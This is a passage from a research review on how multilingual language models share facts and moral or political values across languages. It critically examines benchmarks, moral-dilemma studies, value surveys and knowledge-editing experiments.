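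This transfer was limited and happened mostly early in training. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model recalled over 60% of these facts after a twentieth of the training steps, and progress then slowed or stopped. Recall in Latin-script languages kept improving for longer. The facts mostly involved named entities and relations with few possible answers, such as a place's continent or a person's religion. In Latin-script languages, they also covered a wider range of relations, including citizenship. But questions with few possible answers are the easiest to guess, so some of the apparent transfer may be luck.

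Liu and colleagues studied one model, OLMo-7B, which was trained mostly on English. They observed its training without changing the text, so they can't show that the frequency of a fact caused the model to recall it. Still, their results suggest that much of the agreement between languages doesn't require a shared store, since a model can learn a frequently mentioned fact separately in each language. When OLMo recalled a fact in another language, it almost always recalled it in English too. A shared store would produce this pattern, but so would training text in which English covers nearly everything that the other languages cover.

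Facts learned in one language do transfer to others, even when the model is very unlikely to have seen them before. In *LiveCLKTBench*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) trained each model on documents in one language about films, music releases and sports matches too recent to be in its earlier training data, then asked multiple-choice questions in other languages. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in the training language, it also got about 75% right in the other languages. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

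The same model's transfer score on ECLeKTic was only 23.5%. Guo and colleagues had the model choose among four options, which is easier than producing an answer, and tested it on facts they had just taught it. They also used five languages with plenty of training text. A transfer rate therefore depends on the test, and neither figure measures the share of the model's knowledge that is common to all its languages.

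### Missing, unretrieved and conflicting facts

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in German and wrongly in Korean. The fact may be *missing* in Korean because the model didn't learn it from Korean text and can't reach what it learned from German, as would happen if it stored facts separately for each language. Or the fact may be *present but not retrieved* because the model fails to connect the Korean question with what it has stored, which would fit a single store with language-specific steps. Asking the question once in each language can't distinguish between these explanations.

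A wrong answer sometimes shows what caused the error. Aggarwal and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B which country Dijon is in. In English it answered France, but in Hindi it misread the name as part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil.

Names seem to cause much of the drop in accuracy on translated questions. When Piratla and colleagues restored the original-language names in translated ECLeKTic questions, Gemini 2.0 models regained 60–70% of the lost accuracy. The rest of each question was still in the other language, so the models could evidently interpret it.

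Goldman and colleagues tested a series of hints on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with these results for overall success:

| What the model received | Overall success |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 34.5% |
| A suggestion to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% |
| The name of the language in which the fact is documented | 41.4% |
| That language and the title of the article | 47.4% |
| The relevant text, in its original language | 94.3% |

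The last row shows that the model can nearly always read a text in one language and answer in another, so its difficulty is in recalling the fact. The middle rows show that, given hints, it could recall some facts it didn't produce unaided. The hints may also help it guess, though, since a question about an actor is easier once one knows he is German.

Piratla and colleagues looked for facts that a model has stored but fails to retrieve by asking it the same question many times. One question was when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation with an article only in Hindi, was founded. Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gives the correct answer, 1992, in Hindi. In other languages its answers averaged 1991.7, with a standard deviation of 8.4 years. They argue that if the model had no access to the date, its guesses should centre on a different year. That is reasonable, but a model that had only learned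 that this was a modern Indian organisation might also guess years close to 1992.

The model was unsure of the date and often close to the right one, but with randomness turned off it answered 1986 every time, which looks like a firm false belief.

Piratla and colleagues compared ten answers per language and estimated that for about 90% of ECLeKTic questions, a model's answers in other languages centre on the same answer as in the original language. This figure includes questions where the languages agreed from the start, so it doesn't mean that 90% of *failures* are failures of retrieval. Better evidence of retrieval failure comes from showing the models each question in five additional languages, none of them in the script of the original. GPT-5's overall success rose from 50.9% to 54.8% and DeepSeek-R1's from 23.7% to 35.7%. The extra translations contained no new facts, so the models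 must already have had some of the answers they had failed to give.

If a hint or a repeated question produces the right answer more often than guessing would, the fact was probably present somewhere in the model. If nothing produces it, the researcher may simply not have found the right hint, so parallel questions can't show that a fact is missing. Even when a fact is present, it may not be in a store that the languages share. A Hindi name in an English question might produce the right answer because it gives the model access to a separate Hindi store.

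The last kind of divergence arises when *sources conflict between languages*. For instance, the Korean and English articles about a battle might give different death tolls, and a model might repeat the Korean figure in Korean and the English figure in English. In both cases, it would be retrieving a figure from its training data.

In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated conflicts from gaps by supplying the sources. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, an English Wikipedia article and one on the same subject in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and asked about the same fact in both languages. The facts were newer than the models' training text. When only the non-English article contained the answer, the five commercial models found it about equally well whichever language the question was in, while the three small open-weight models did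 12 to 18 points worse when asked in English.

The researchers then altered the English article so that it gave a different answer. All eight models tended to follow whichever article was in the language of the question. On average, they gave the non-English article's answer 56 percentage points more often when asked in that language than when asked in English. The preference also held when the researchers swapped the two accounts. After the swap, GPT-5.5 gave the English article's answer to 76.5% of the English questions and 20.4% of the non-English ones.

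The prompt included both articles each time, so the models could give different answers in two languages from the same information. Facts stored in a model's weights may behave differently, but if they behave similarly, a model could hold both casualty figures in one shared store and give one or the other depending on the language of the question.

Parallel questions can help to identify a conflict of this kind if the researcher also checks the sources. The model should give one number of dead in Korean and a different one in English, even when the questions are repeated or reworded, and each number should match texts in that language. Consistent answers aren't enough by themselves, because a model can also repeat a popular misconception in one language. If the developer hasn't published the training text, the researcher can only check what Korean and English sources generally say, which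 may differ from what the model was trained on.

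## Moral dilemmas and value surveys put to one model in several languages

Researchers compare a model's moral judgments either with people's judgments or with the model's own judgments in another language, because there is no reference work to check them against. The two comparisons are easy to confuse, and they can give opposite results.

Three studies from 2024 found that models' moral answers depend on the language of the question. Khandelwal and colleagues tested models in six languages with the Defining Issues Test, which psychologists use to assess how people reason about dilemmas. Agarwal and colleagues also used six languages to test how models apply ethical policies to dilemmas. Jin and colleagues used MultiTP, a set of trolley problems (choices about whom a runaway vehicle should hit) in more than 100 languages. The models in these studies are several generations old.

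### Thirteen open models in six languages

Farid and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models had between 2 and 70 billion parameters and included Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, both from 2026. Each model read a prompt in the test language, reasoned step by step and gave a verdict. The material came from four datasets:

| Dataset | Material | Whose judgments count as correct |
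|---|---|---|
| MoralExceptQA | 148 cases of breaking a rule, some of them excusable | English-language participants |
| ETHICS | Items on common sense, duty, justice, well-being and character, from a collection of over 130,000 | English-language annotators |
| CMoralEval | 6,072 items pairing a situation with a right or wrong action | Chinese annotators |
| UniMoral | 194 choices between two actions in each language | Speakers of each of the six languages |

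A machine-translation model translated the first three datasets into the other languages. UniMoral needed no translation, because its dilemmas and judgments come from speakers of each language.

The results are F1 scores, which measure how well a model's answers match a set of labels, here the human judgments. For each label, such as "permissible", F1 combines precision (the share of the model's "permissible" verdicts that people agreed with) and recall (the share of people's "permissible" verdicts that the model also gave):

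$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The final score is the average of the label scores, with more weight on common labels. A perfect match scores 1. If two answers are equally common, guessing at random scores about 0.5 and giving the same answer every time scores about 0.33.

On UniMoral, the 13 models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Farid and colleagues conclude that models judge differently in different languages, and that they do best in English even when native speakers of the other languages supply the labels. English's advantage is much less clear on the Chinese dilemmas, where no language averaged much above the 0.5 or so that guessing would give.

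F1 doesn't measure agreement between languages. A model could give identical verdicts in English and Hindi and still score differently, because English and Hindi speakers may disagree. Equal scores don't prove consistency either. If a model matches the human label on 75 of 100 dilemmas in both English and Spanish, its verdicts in the two languages could be identical or differ on as many as 50 dilemmas.

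A separate analysis compares the models' verdicts across languages. On the English datasets, their English verdicts differed from their Spanish ones 18% of the time, from their Russian ones 20% and from their Chinese ones 21%. On the Chinese dilemmas, the Chinese and English verdicts differed 18% of the time. For these pairs, the models gave the same verdict about four times in five. The analysis did not measure how often verdicts change when a dilemma is reworded in the same language, so ordinary inconsistency may account for some of the differences.

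### Different values or a broken test?

Neither poor Hindi nor a difference between the models' values in Hindi and those of Hindi speakers explains the Hindi score of 0.32 well. A model that guessed because it understood no Hindi should score around 0.5 if the labels are evenly split. To score far lower because of its values, a model would have to disagree with Hindi speakers on most dilemmas.

The individual scores point towards a technical fault. Two Llama models scored 0.79 and 0.70 on the Hindi dilemmas, while the other eleven scored 0.35 or less. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored only 0.13, yet it scored 0.93 on the Hindi version of the common-sense questions in ETHICS, which ask whether an action is clearly wrong. It can evidently read Hindi and make simple moral judgments in it. On UniMoral, it may have chosen the same option almost every time or answered in a form that the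 scoring program couldn't read. Farid and colleagues give an example from another dataset, a Hindi answer from which they couldn't extract a verdict.

Language skill probably explains some of the other gaps. On UniMoral's Arabic dilemmas, the three smaller Qwen3.5 models scored 0.35 or less, but the 27-billion-parameter version scored 0.90, the same as in English. Better Arabic would explain that jump more easily than the larger model suddenly adopting Arabic speakers' values. Larger models don't always do better, though, since the largest Gemma 4 model did worse in Arabic and Hindi than some of the smaller ones.

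### Whether the reasons are the same

The models also had to explain their verdicts. In one scenario, someone has stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking, and the model has to judge whether that is a reasonable explanation. In Arabic, the model called it unreasonable, saying that the trainer could no longer train effectively. In English and Chinese, it accepted the explanation because the need for rest is a relevant reason. In Russian, it also accepted the explanation, but its reason was that overwork might be a sign of an inefficient trainer.

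Farid and colleagues had a Llama model score the explanations from Qwen3.5-27B, the best-scoring model, for ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare, received the most weight in five of the six languages, with between 38% and 56% of the total. In Hindi, deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties, received the most, with 38%. An expert who checked 40 of the explanations mostly agreed with the Llama model's scores, though less closely in Hindi than in English. The researchers conclude that language changes a model's judgments much more than it changes the moral ideas behind them.

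The prompts make this conclusion less convincing, because many of them told the model which framework to use. The prompt for the well-being questions, for example, cast the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics and asked which action would produce the greatest overall welfare. The same prompts were used in every language, so the explanations were bound to have a lot in common. A fairer test would let the model choose the framework.

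Farid and colleagues also tested whether moral concerns such as care and fairness predict the verdicts. In nearly 265,000 verdicts on translated material, wording related to care was associated with more permissive verdicts in four of the six languages. On UniMoral, where they used human annotators' own moral values instead of wording, care did not predict the models' choices in any language. Farid and colleagues take this as a sign that the models weigh values inconsistently. But the two analyses measure different things, and with only 194 dilemmas per language, the UniMoral analysis could easily miss a real effect.

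Finally, the researchers searched the public training text of OLMo-2, one of the 13 models, for exact matches with its answers. Only about 3% of the text in its English answers matched, so the model was not simply copying moral arguments. The matching web documents were mostly in the language of the answer: 97% for English answers and 89% for Chinese ones. The researchers infer that similar moral reasoning can come from different texts in each language. However, a search for exact matches would almost always find documents in the same language, because a Chinese sentence won't match an English document even if the model learned the idea from it. Many of the matches also look incidental. The pages that most often matched Chinese answers include academic-assistance sites for students in New Zealand.

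### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

When someone asks a question in Chinese, a model will often reason in Chinese too. Li and colleagues varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately, testing every combination of English and Chinese on nine models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They used 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from CMoralEval into the same format. The model had to say whether the writer had acted wrongly.

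They illustrate the design with the parents who demand a paternity test from their son's girlfriend:

| Language of the story | Language of the reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | Condemns the ultimatum |
| English | Chinese | Sides with the parents |
| Chinese | English | Condemns the ultimatum |
| Chinese | Chinese | Sides with the parents |

The verdict depends entirely on the language of the reasoning. When it reasons in English, the model gives more weight to equality and objects to the parents' power over the girlfriend, while in Chinese it gives more weight to loyalty and protecting the family line. An ordinary test compares only the first and last rows, so it couldn't have shown whether the language of the story or of the reasoning changed the verdict.

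Most dilemmas are less tidy. To measure the overall effect for each model, Li and colleagues changed one language while holding the other fixed, and recorded how far the share of "acted wrongly" verdicts moved. If $Y(s, r)$ is that share for story language $s$ and reasoning language $r$, the effect of the reasoning language is

$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \frac{|Y(\text{en},\text{zh}) - Y(\text{en},\text{en})| + |Y(\text{zh},\text{zh}) - Y(\text{zh},\text{en})|}{2}$$

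and they calculated the effect of the story language in the same way. On the Reddit posts, changing the reasoning language moved the share by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the story language moved it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same, at 6.9 and 3.3. Reasoning in Chinese tended to make the models more lenient.

These are net shifts, and most of the individual changes cancel out. On the Reddit posts, changing either the story language or the reasoning language reversed about 18% of verdicts. If the share of condemnations moves by 7 points, then about 12 or 13 verdicts in 100 changed in one direction and 5 or 6 in the other. If it moves by only 3.5 points, the split is about 11 to 7. So changing the reasoning language shifts verdicts more consistently in one direction, but it doesn't change more of them. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the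 story language reversed slightly more verdicts (16%) than changing the reasoning language did (13%).

The averages also depend heavily on a few models. Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit test on eight models with translations from Google Translate, to check that their original translations, which a language model had produced, weren't responsible. The overall pattern survived:

| Model | Shift from story language (points) | Shift from reasoning language (points) |
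|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 6.71 | 27.88 |
| DeepSeek | 2.78 | 10.41 |
| Nemotron | 0.80 | 7.69 |
| Qwen | 4.02 | 4.61 |
| GLM | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| Grok | 2.54 | 2.77 |
| GPT-OSS | 2.65 | 2.77 |
| Claude | 3.48 | 2.42 |
| Average | 3.35 | 7.79 |

Ernie, DeepSeek and Nemotron account for nearly all of the difference between the two averages. For the other five models, the two languages matter about equally.

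### What the reasoning instruction changes

To control the reasoning language, Li and colleagues told each model something like "You are a native English speaker who thinks exclusively in English." This instruction could also lead the model to role-play someone with an English speaker's values, whatever language it reasons in.

Ernie's results suggest that the instruction to reason in a particular language matters, not just the language the model then reasons in. When Ernie read Reddit posts in Chinese and was told to reason in English, it did so only 37% of the time. Yet its baseline severity was about the same as when it read and reasoned in English, and far higher than when it was told to reason in Chinese. If only the language of the written reasoning mattered, the effect should have been weaker. The same puzzle appears across the nine models. The three that followed the instruction least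 often had an average reasoning effect of 10.7 points, compared with 5.2 for the other six.

Role-playing may not be the whole explanation. In a small experiment with 30 stories, the researchers told three models to answer in Chinese but to apply exactly the moral standards they would use in English. This reduced the number of changed verdicts by 12% to 33%, depending on the model. Either something besides role-playing also changed the verdicts, or the models couldn't fully follow the instruction.

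The models' Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as their English reasoning, measured in characters. Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing, but the models may have deliberated less as well. Li and colleagues found that shorter reasoning went with more lenient verdicts.

They also asked whether similar reasoning leads to the same verdict. Among the quarter of English–Chinese pairs with the most similar reasoning, 14.5% ended in different verdicts, compared with 19.3% of all pairs. The figure fell to 2.9% when the short explanations accompanying the verdicts were also highly similar. That drop is partly to be expected, because the model explains each verdict after giving it, and explanations of opposite verdicts are unlikely to read alike.

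### Different values or different severity

A model that becomes more lenient in Chinese may have different priorities in Chinese, or only a higher bar for condemning anyone. Li and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities with a statistical model of the verdicts. Five language models first rated each story for how much its writer cared about avoiding harm, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity, on a scale from −2 to 2. The researchers split authority into family and social authority, which made seven ratings per story. They then fitted

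$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{d} \beta_d x_d$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model condemns the writer and $x_d$ is the story's rating on concern $d$. The intercept $\beta_0$ reflects how severe the model is in general. Each $\beta_d$ reflects how much a particular concern affects its verdict.

The intercept changed considerably with the reasoning language. For Ernie on the English Reddit posts, it fell from 0.22 to −0.73 when the reasoning switched from English to Chinese, which lowers the chance of condemnation for a story rated zero on every concern from about 55% to about 33%. The order of the concerns changed much less, with an average correlation of 0.88 between a model's rankings in different conditions, where 1 would mean an identical order. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have the same priorities in Chinese but apply them more leniently.

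This result suggests that the same concerns shape the verdict in both languages and that only the threshold differs. It is the best evidence from moral questions for one shared store with language-specific steps. The paternity test looks unusual by comparison, because there the model's priorities seem to change along with its verdict.

The language models' ratings are the weak point. Two bilingual researchers rated 40 cases, most of them deliberately difficult. Their average was within one point of the models' rating at least 78% of the time for every concern, but the two sets of ratings ranked the cases quite differently. The correlation was 0.65 for harm, no higher than 0.39 for any other concern, and slightly negative for equality. If the ratings don't capture what a story is about, a stable ranking of concerns is weaker evidence of a model's values.

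### European survey questions translated by people

The evidence so far comes from dilemmas, many of them machine-translated. Survey questions are more directly about values. In 2024, Moore and colleagues found that large models answered value questions fairly consistently across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones such as euthanasia.

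*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) used better translations. Its 142 questions come from the European Values Study, an international survey in which professionals and researchers adapt the questions for each country. The questions are in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. The title refers to whether a model behaves like a polyglot, with one set of opinions in every language, or like a multitude of monolingual speakers who disagree with each other.

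They first gave ten questions to more than thirty open-weight models. Because the order and formatting of answer options can skew survey results, they put each question in all 120 possible orders of its five options, with letters or numbers as labels and three different endings to the prompt. Across eight languages, that makes 5,760 versions of each question. They took the option label with the highest probability as the model's answer, rather than having it write one.

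Most models failed this test of basic stability. Only seven, all instruction-tuned, gave their most common answer more than 40% of the time, where random choice would give 20%. Labat and colleagues asked these seven another 14 questions. Over all 24, the most stable model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave its most common answer 59% of the time, or 77% if "agree" and "strongly agree" count as the same answer. Size helped less by that looser standard, on which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (69%) scored higher than the 32-billion-parameter version (64%). Moore and colleagues had suggested that models below about 32 billion parameters couldn't answer such questions reliably.

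To see how much of the instability came from language, the researchers used *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the language reduces uncertainty about the answer:

$$I(R;L) = H(R) - H(R \mid L)$$

Here $H(R)$ is the uncertainty about the response, in bits, and $H(R \mid L)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the language is known. Suppose a model always agrees with a statement in four languages and always disagrees in the other four. Its answers have one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the language removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the model instead agrees half the time in every language, the uncertainty is still one bit, but knowing the language removes none of it, so the mutual information is 0.

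For the seven models, language accounted for between about a sixth and a third of the uncertainty. Labat and colleagues report that language was more informative than the order of the options, but this depends on how they scaled the figures. In bits, the two were about equal. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 0.19 for language and 0.21 for order, and Qwen2.5-72B averaged 0.28 and 0.24. The researchers scaled the figures because order has 120 possible values and can therefore look informative by chance. But with 5,760 answers to each question, chance should add only about 0.03 bits, so shuffling the options seems to matter roughly as much as changing the language.

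The differences between questions are more revealing. This table shows how many of the eight languages had "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" as the most common answer:

| Statement | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Employers should prefer men to women | 0 / 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 8 |
| Same-sex couples make equally good parents | 8 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| People need a job to develop their talents | 7 / 0 / 1 | 3 / 4 / 1 |
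| Children have a duty to care for ill parents | 8 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 2 / 1 |
| Work comes before spare time | 2 / 3 / 3 | 0 / 3 / 5 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 1 / 1 / 6 | 1 / 0 / 7 |

In all eight languages, all seven models disagreed with the statement about jobs for men and women. They were nearly unanimous about same-sex parents and about paying to prevent pollution. Answers differed most between languages on the last four statements in the table, which all concern work or family duty. The models' answers varied a great deal on whether people exaggerate global warming, but language explained little of that variation.

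Labat and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain the pattern. Developers train models to avoid harm, which often includes rejecting discrimination and protecting the environment, but they probably give less guidance on whether work should come before leisure. The unanimous answers would then come from the developers' guidelines and the rest from the pretraining text.

The natural test would be to compare each model with its pretrained-only version, but those versions answered too erratically for this method to be much use. Similar pretraining texts could also explain the unanimous answers, since all eight languages are European.

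### Whether the differences match national opinion

If a model learned separate values from the texts in each language, its answers in each language should roughly resemble the opinions of the people who write in it. Vicario and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Each question asks how far something, such as tax evasion, divorce, euthanasia or the death penalty, can be justified on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

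The researchers asked each question ten times in every language used in the surveys and averaged the answers for each language. They scored each country by weighting these averages by the share of its respondents who had completed the survey in each language. For Switzerland, the weights were about 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian.

The model's answers varied by language, but not in the way national opinion varies. They matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The model's answers also differed less between Western and non-Western countries than the survey responses did.

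The model's answers varied little on homosexuality, abortion and divorce, where public opinion differs widely between countries, and they stayed near the range of Western countries. On political violence, which people in nearly every country reject, its answers varied more than public opinion does. Translation may partly explain this, since "political violence" could suggest anything from a scuffle at a protest to an assassination. The model condemned bribery and tax evasion almost everywhere, and more strongly than people do.

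The direction of the bias on personal morality is unclear because Vicario and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of it. They describe the model as more restrictive than non-Western publics, but also as close to Western publics, who are more accepting than non-Western ones.

Some of the mismatch was unavoidable, because no model could reproduce differences between countries that share a language from the prompt language alone. Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia all completed the survey entirely in Arabic, so they get the same score from the model, however much their answers differ from country to country.

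The results still count against a simple version of the separate-stores hypothesis, in which a model answering in a language expresses the values of that language's speakers. But they don't show that the model has a shared store, because it could learn different values from the text in each language and still fail to match the surveys. The text in a language isn't a representative sample of its speakers' opinions, since some of it is translated and people who write online may differ from those who answer surveys.

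### Bilingual people

People's moral choices can also change with the language they use. In *Your morals depend on language* (2014), Costa and colleagues reported that people are more willing to make utilitarian choices, such as sacrificing one person to save five, in a foreign language than in their native one. The researchers attributed this to a weaker emotional response in a foreign language. Li and colleagues cite later studies (Geipel et al., 2015; Hayakawa et al., 2017; Stankovic et al., 2022) which found that people's moral judgments also tend to be more lenient in a foreign language.

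Bilingual people can answer the same dilemma differently in different languages, though they presumably don't have a separate conscience for each. A change of verdict between languages is therefore not enough to show that a model has separate values for each language. This comparison doesn't make a shared core any more likely, because a model with separate values for each language would also change its verdicts.

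The cause may not be the same either. The effect in people depends on which language is foreign to them, and it isn't obvious what a model's native language would be. If it is English, because English dominates the training text of many models, greater leniency in Chinese resembles the human effect. But when Li and colleagues switched both the story and the reasoning from English to Chinese, four of the five Chinese-made models also became more lenient on the Reddit posts. The share of condemnations fell from 37% to 24% for Qwen and from 43% to 31% for DeepSeek. If these models' native language is Chinese, this is the reverse of what happens in people. But their developers may have used more English text than Chinese, so the result doesn't rule out the comparison with people.

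The Hindi explanations that Farid and colleagues analysed also fit the analogy poorly. If Hindi is foreign to Qwen3.5, its explanations should be more utilitarian in Hindi than in English, but they relied more on duties and rules. The analogy with leniency is also loose, because being willing to sacrifice one person for five isn't the same as being willing to excuse someone who has behaved badly towards a relative.

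Researchers can come close to rewriting a model's values in one language to see whether they also change in another, though psychologists can't do this with a person.

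## Experiments that change a model in one language and test it in others

Answers can agree across languages simply because the training texts do, and editing a model helps avoid this problem. Suppose a researcher edits a model to complete the English phrase "Alan Turing was born in" with "Kyoto", a claim that Hindi sources don't make. If the model then also answers Kyoto in Hindi, the edit probably changed something that both languages use.

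If a change made in English leaves the Hindi answer the same, the model may store the information separately for Hindi, or the change may have affected only a step that the model uses for English. This result is therefore evidence against sharing, but it is weaker than the strong evidence for sharing that a changed Hindi answer would provide.

Opinions have no true answer to replace, so researchers use a different experiment for them. They train a model towards one view with text in a single language, then compare its answers in several languages before and after the training.

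### Editing one fact at a time

Ifergan and colleagues took about 35,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into sentences for a model to complete. The sentences cover 13 languages and seven scripts, with three wordings of each kind of fact in every language. The main tests used pretrained-only versions of BLOOM, Qwen, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters.

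For each language, Ifergan and colleagues picked 500 facts that the model already answered correctly in that language. They paired each fact with a false answer drawn at random from other facts of the same kind, so a birthplace would become some other city. Then they changed the model's weights to make it give the false answer in that language, and asked for the same fact in all 13 languages. They counted only the exact false answer as a sign of sharing between languages. If the edit merely disrupted the model and it named a third city, that did not count.

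They made the changes in three ways. ROME, an existing editing method, relies on the finding that models recall facts largely in their middle layers, where a name's representation triggers information about the person or thing named. It makes a small calculated change to one layer, so that "Alan Turing" triggers the false city. MEMIT spreads a similar change over several layers. The third method trains the middle layers on the false sentence. The results of the three methods correlated at 0.87, and the main figures come from MEMIT. After the edits, the models still answered over 70% of questions about unrelated facts correctly on average.

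The measure of sharing from language A to language B is

$$\text{sharing}(A, B) = \frac{\text{facts whose false answer also appears in } B}{\text{facts successfully edited in } A}$$

If 400 edits succeed in English and the false answer also appears in French for 100 of them, sharing from English to French is 25%. Ifergan and colleagues compare sharing with agreement, the percentage of facts the model knows in one language that it also knows in another.

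### More agreement than sharing

On average, the models recalled a fact correctly in 1.9 to 2.8 languages, depending on the model. An edit showed up in only 1.5 to 2.0, including the language in which the researchers made it, so on average it reached at most one other language.

The averages hide large differences between pairs of languages. These are some of the results for Mistral:

| Edited language → tested language | Agreement before the edit | False answer in the tested language | False answer in the edited language, across wordings |
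|---|---|---|---|
| English → Spanish | 48% | 41% | 57% |
| Russian → Ukrainian | 41% | 45% | 51% |
| Russian → English | 70% | 31% | 51% |
| Chinese → English | 44% | 2% | 38% |
| Hebrew → Chinese | 72% | 1% | 23% |

Of the facts Mistral got right in Hebrew, it also got 72% right in Chinese, but almost none of the false answers passed from Hebrew to Chinese. Mistral got only about 4% of the facts right in Hebrew, compared with 38% in English. Those few are probably well-known facts that Chinese texts also mention often, which would explain the high agreement.

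Languages that use the same script shared far more facts than languages with different scripts. Edits made in Russian reached Ukrainian more often than they reached English, even though Mistral's Russian facts agreed more with its English facts than with its Ukrainian ones. For pairs with different scripts, BLOOM, which was designed to be multilingual, had the highest averages of the four models, but they were only 8.4% for sharing and 36% for agreement.

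The last column of the table is a paraphrase baseline, which shows how often an edit held up across different wordings in the language where it was made. Hebrew edits produced the false answer only 23% of the time across the three wordings, so many of them hardly changed what the model could recall even in Hebrew and had little chance of affecting its answers in Chinese. Still, weak edits can't explain the whole difference between scripts. Chinese edits held up 38% of the time in Chinese but carried over to English only 2% of the time, while Russian edits held up 51% of the time in Russian and carried over to English 31% of the time.

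Ifergan and colleagues also estimated how much a model could gain from full sharing between languages, but their figures conflict. The models knew 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, but only 27.6% in their best language. Making everything they knew available in their best language would raise accuracy there by about 54%, close to the 53% in the body of the paper. The abstract instead gives an increase of 150%, as does the version published in 2025. This is most likely a mistake, since 42.5 is about 154% *of* 27.6. Even the smaller figure may be too high, because a model had up to 39 chances to get each fact right (three wordings in 13 languages) and probably guessed some correctly by luck.

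### An earlier editing study

Qi and colleagues ran a smaller editing experiment in 2023. They inserted a few new facts into a model in English and found that each fact carried over only to languages with a high RankC score with English. They call this preliminary evidence that consistency predicts whether a new fact will transfer.

Qi and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Ifergan and colleagues, who found high agreement between languages with little sharing. But Qi and colleagues made their edits only in English, and in Ifergan and colleagues' later study, English edits also carried over more often to languages that agreed more with English. Mistral's English answers agreed most with its French, Italian and Spanish ones (47–50%), and English edits reached those languages most often (38–41%). Both figures were much lower for Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian, and lower again for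 Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic. The largest mismatches between agreement and sharing came from edits in languages the model handled poorly, such as Hebrew, so Qi and colleagues couldn't have found them with English edits alone.

Neither study can show whether consistency itself affects transfer, because the languages most consistent with English mostly use the Latin alphabet. A shared script could produce both the consistency and the transfer.

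### Why an edit might not spread

An edit can fail to spread between two languages even when they share the fact. A model may have several routes to the same answer, and an edit may change only one of them. If the model has two routes from Turing to London, and only the English question depends on the edited one, the Hindi question will still produce London. Ifergan and colleagues acknowledge that edits made in other ways might spread differently between languages. All three of their methods changed the middle layers, so the close match between their results doesn't rule this out.

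These experiments can also miss a fact that two languages share, because a name can take a different form in each. ROME and MEMIT attach the false answer to the model's internal representation of a name in the edited language. If 图灵, the Chinese form of Turing, produces a slightly different representation at the edited layer, it may not trigger the false answer, even if both forms led to the same stored fact before the edit.

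When an edit carries over between languages with the same alphabet, shared spelling could be mistaken for a shared concept. "Alan Turing" is spelled identically in English, French and Italian, so an edit tied to those letters could appear in all three. Ifergan and colleagues suspect that the way models divide text into word pieces contributes to this transfer. A useful check would be to compare edits to names that are spelled the same in two Latin-script languages with edits to names that differ, such as Munich, which is Monaco di Baviera in Italian.

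The choice of facts also weakens the comparison, because Ifergan and colleagues required the model to recall each fact only in the edited language. Mistral failed to recall more than half of its Chinese facts in English, so in those cases there may have been no shared fact to edit. Testing only facts that the model can recall in both languages would answer the question more directly.

Finally, the models date from 2022 and 2023, and the training data for Llama 2 and Mistral was mainly English. Larger models with more multilingual training may share more across languages.

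### Pushing a model left or right in English

Political opinions spread much more evenly across languages in Weeber and colleagues' experiment. The researchers first tested 15 instruction-tuned models to find ones whose opinions stayed stable across several wordings of the prompt. The models had to agree or disagree with 239 statements in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, taken from European voting advice websites, which match voters with parties.

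Six models passed at least half of the robustness tests, and their opinions differed little between languages. Across all the statements, Weeber and colleagues found no significant difference between English and any other language, although answers in German, Spanish and Italian were more favourable to environmental protection. The models mostly leaned left and didn't reproduce the differences in public opinion between the countries where these languages are spoken.

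To find out whether these opinions were shared across languages, the researchers trained two of the six models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Phi 3.5 with about 3 billion. They used 10,000 statements from English-language party manifestos. The training method, *direct preference optimisation*, gives a model two answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. One version of each model learned to agree with left-wing statements and disagree with right-wing ones, and another learned the reverse. Half the statements were left-wing and half were right-wing, so neither version could succeed by agreeing with everything. Each statement appeared twice, once with each order of the answer options, which made 20,000 examples per version.

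After this English-only training, the models' opinions moved by similar amounts in all five languages. Phi showed no significant differences between languages afterwards. Llama showed one clear difference on a policy issue after right-wing training, when its answers about expanding the welfare state differed significantly between languages. The shift to the right was larger than the shift to the left because the models had started on the left.

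This is good evidence that the five languages share whatever the training changed, though the non-significant differences don't prove that the shifts were exactly equal.

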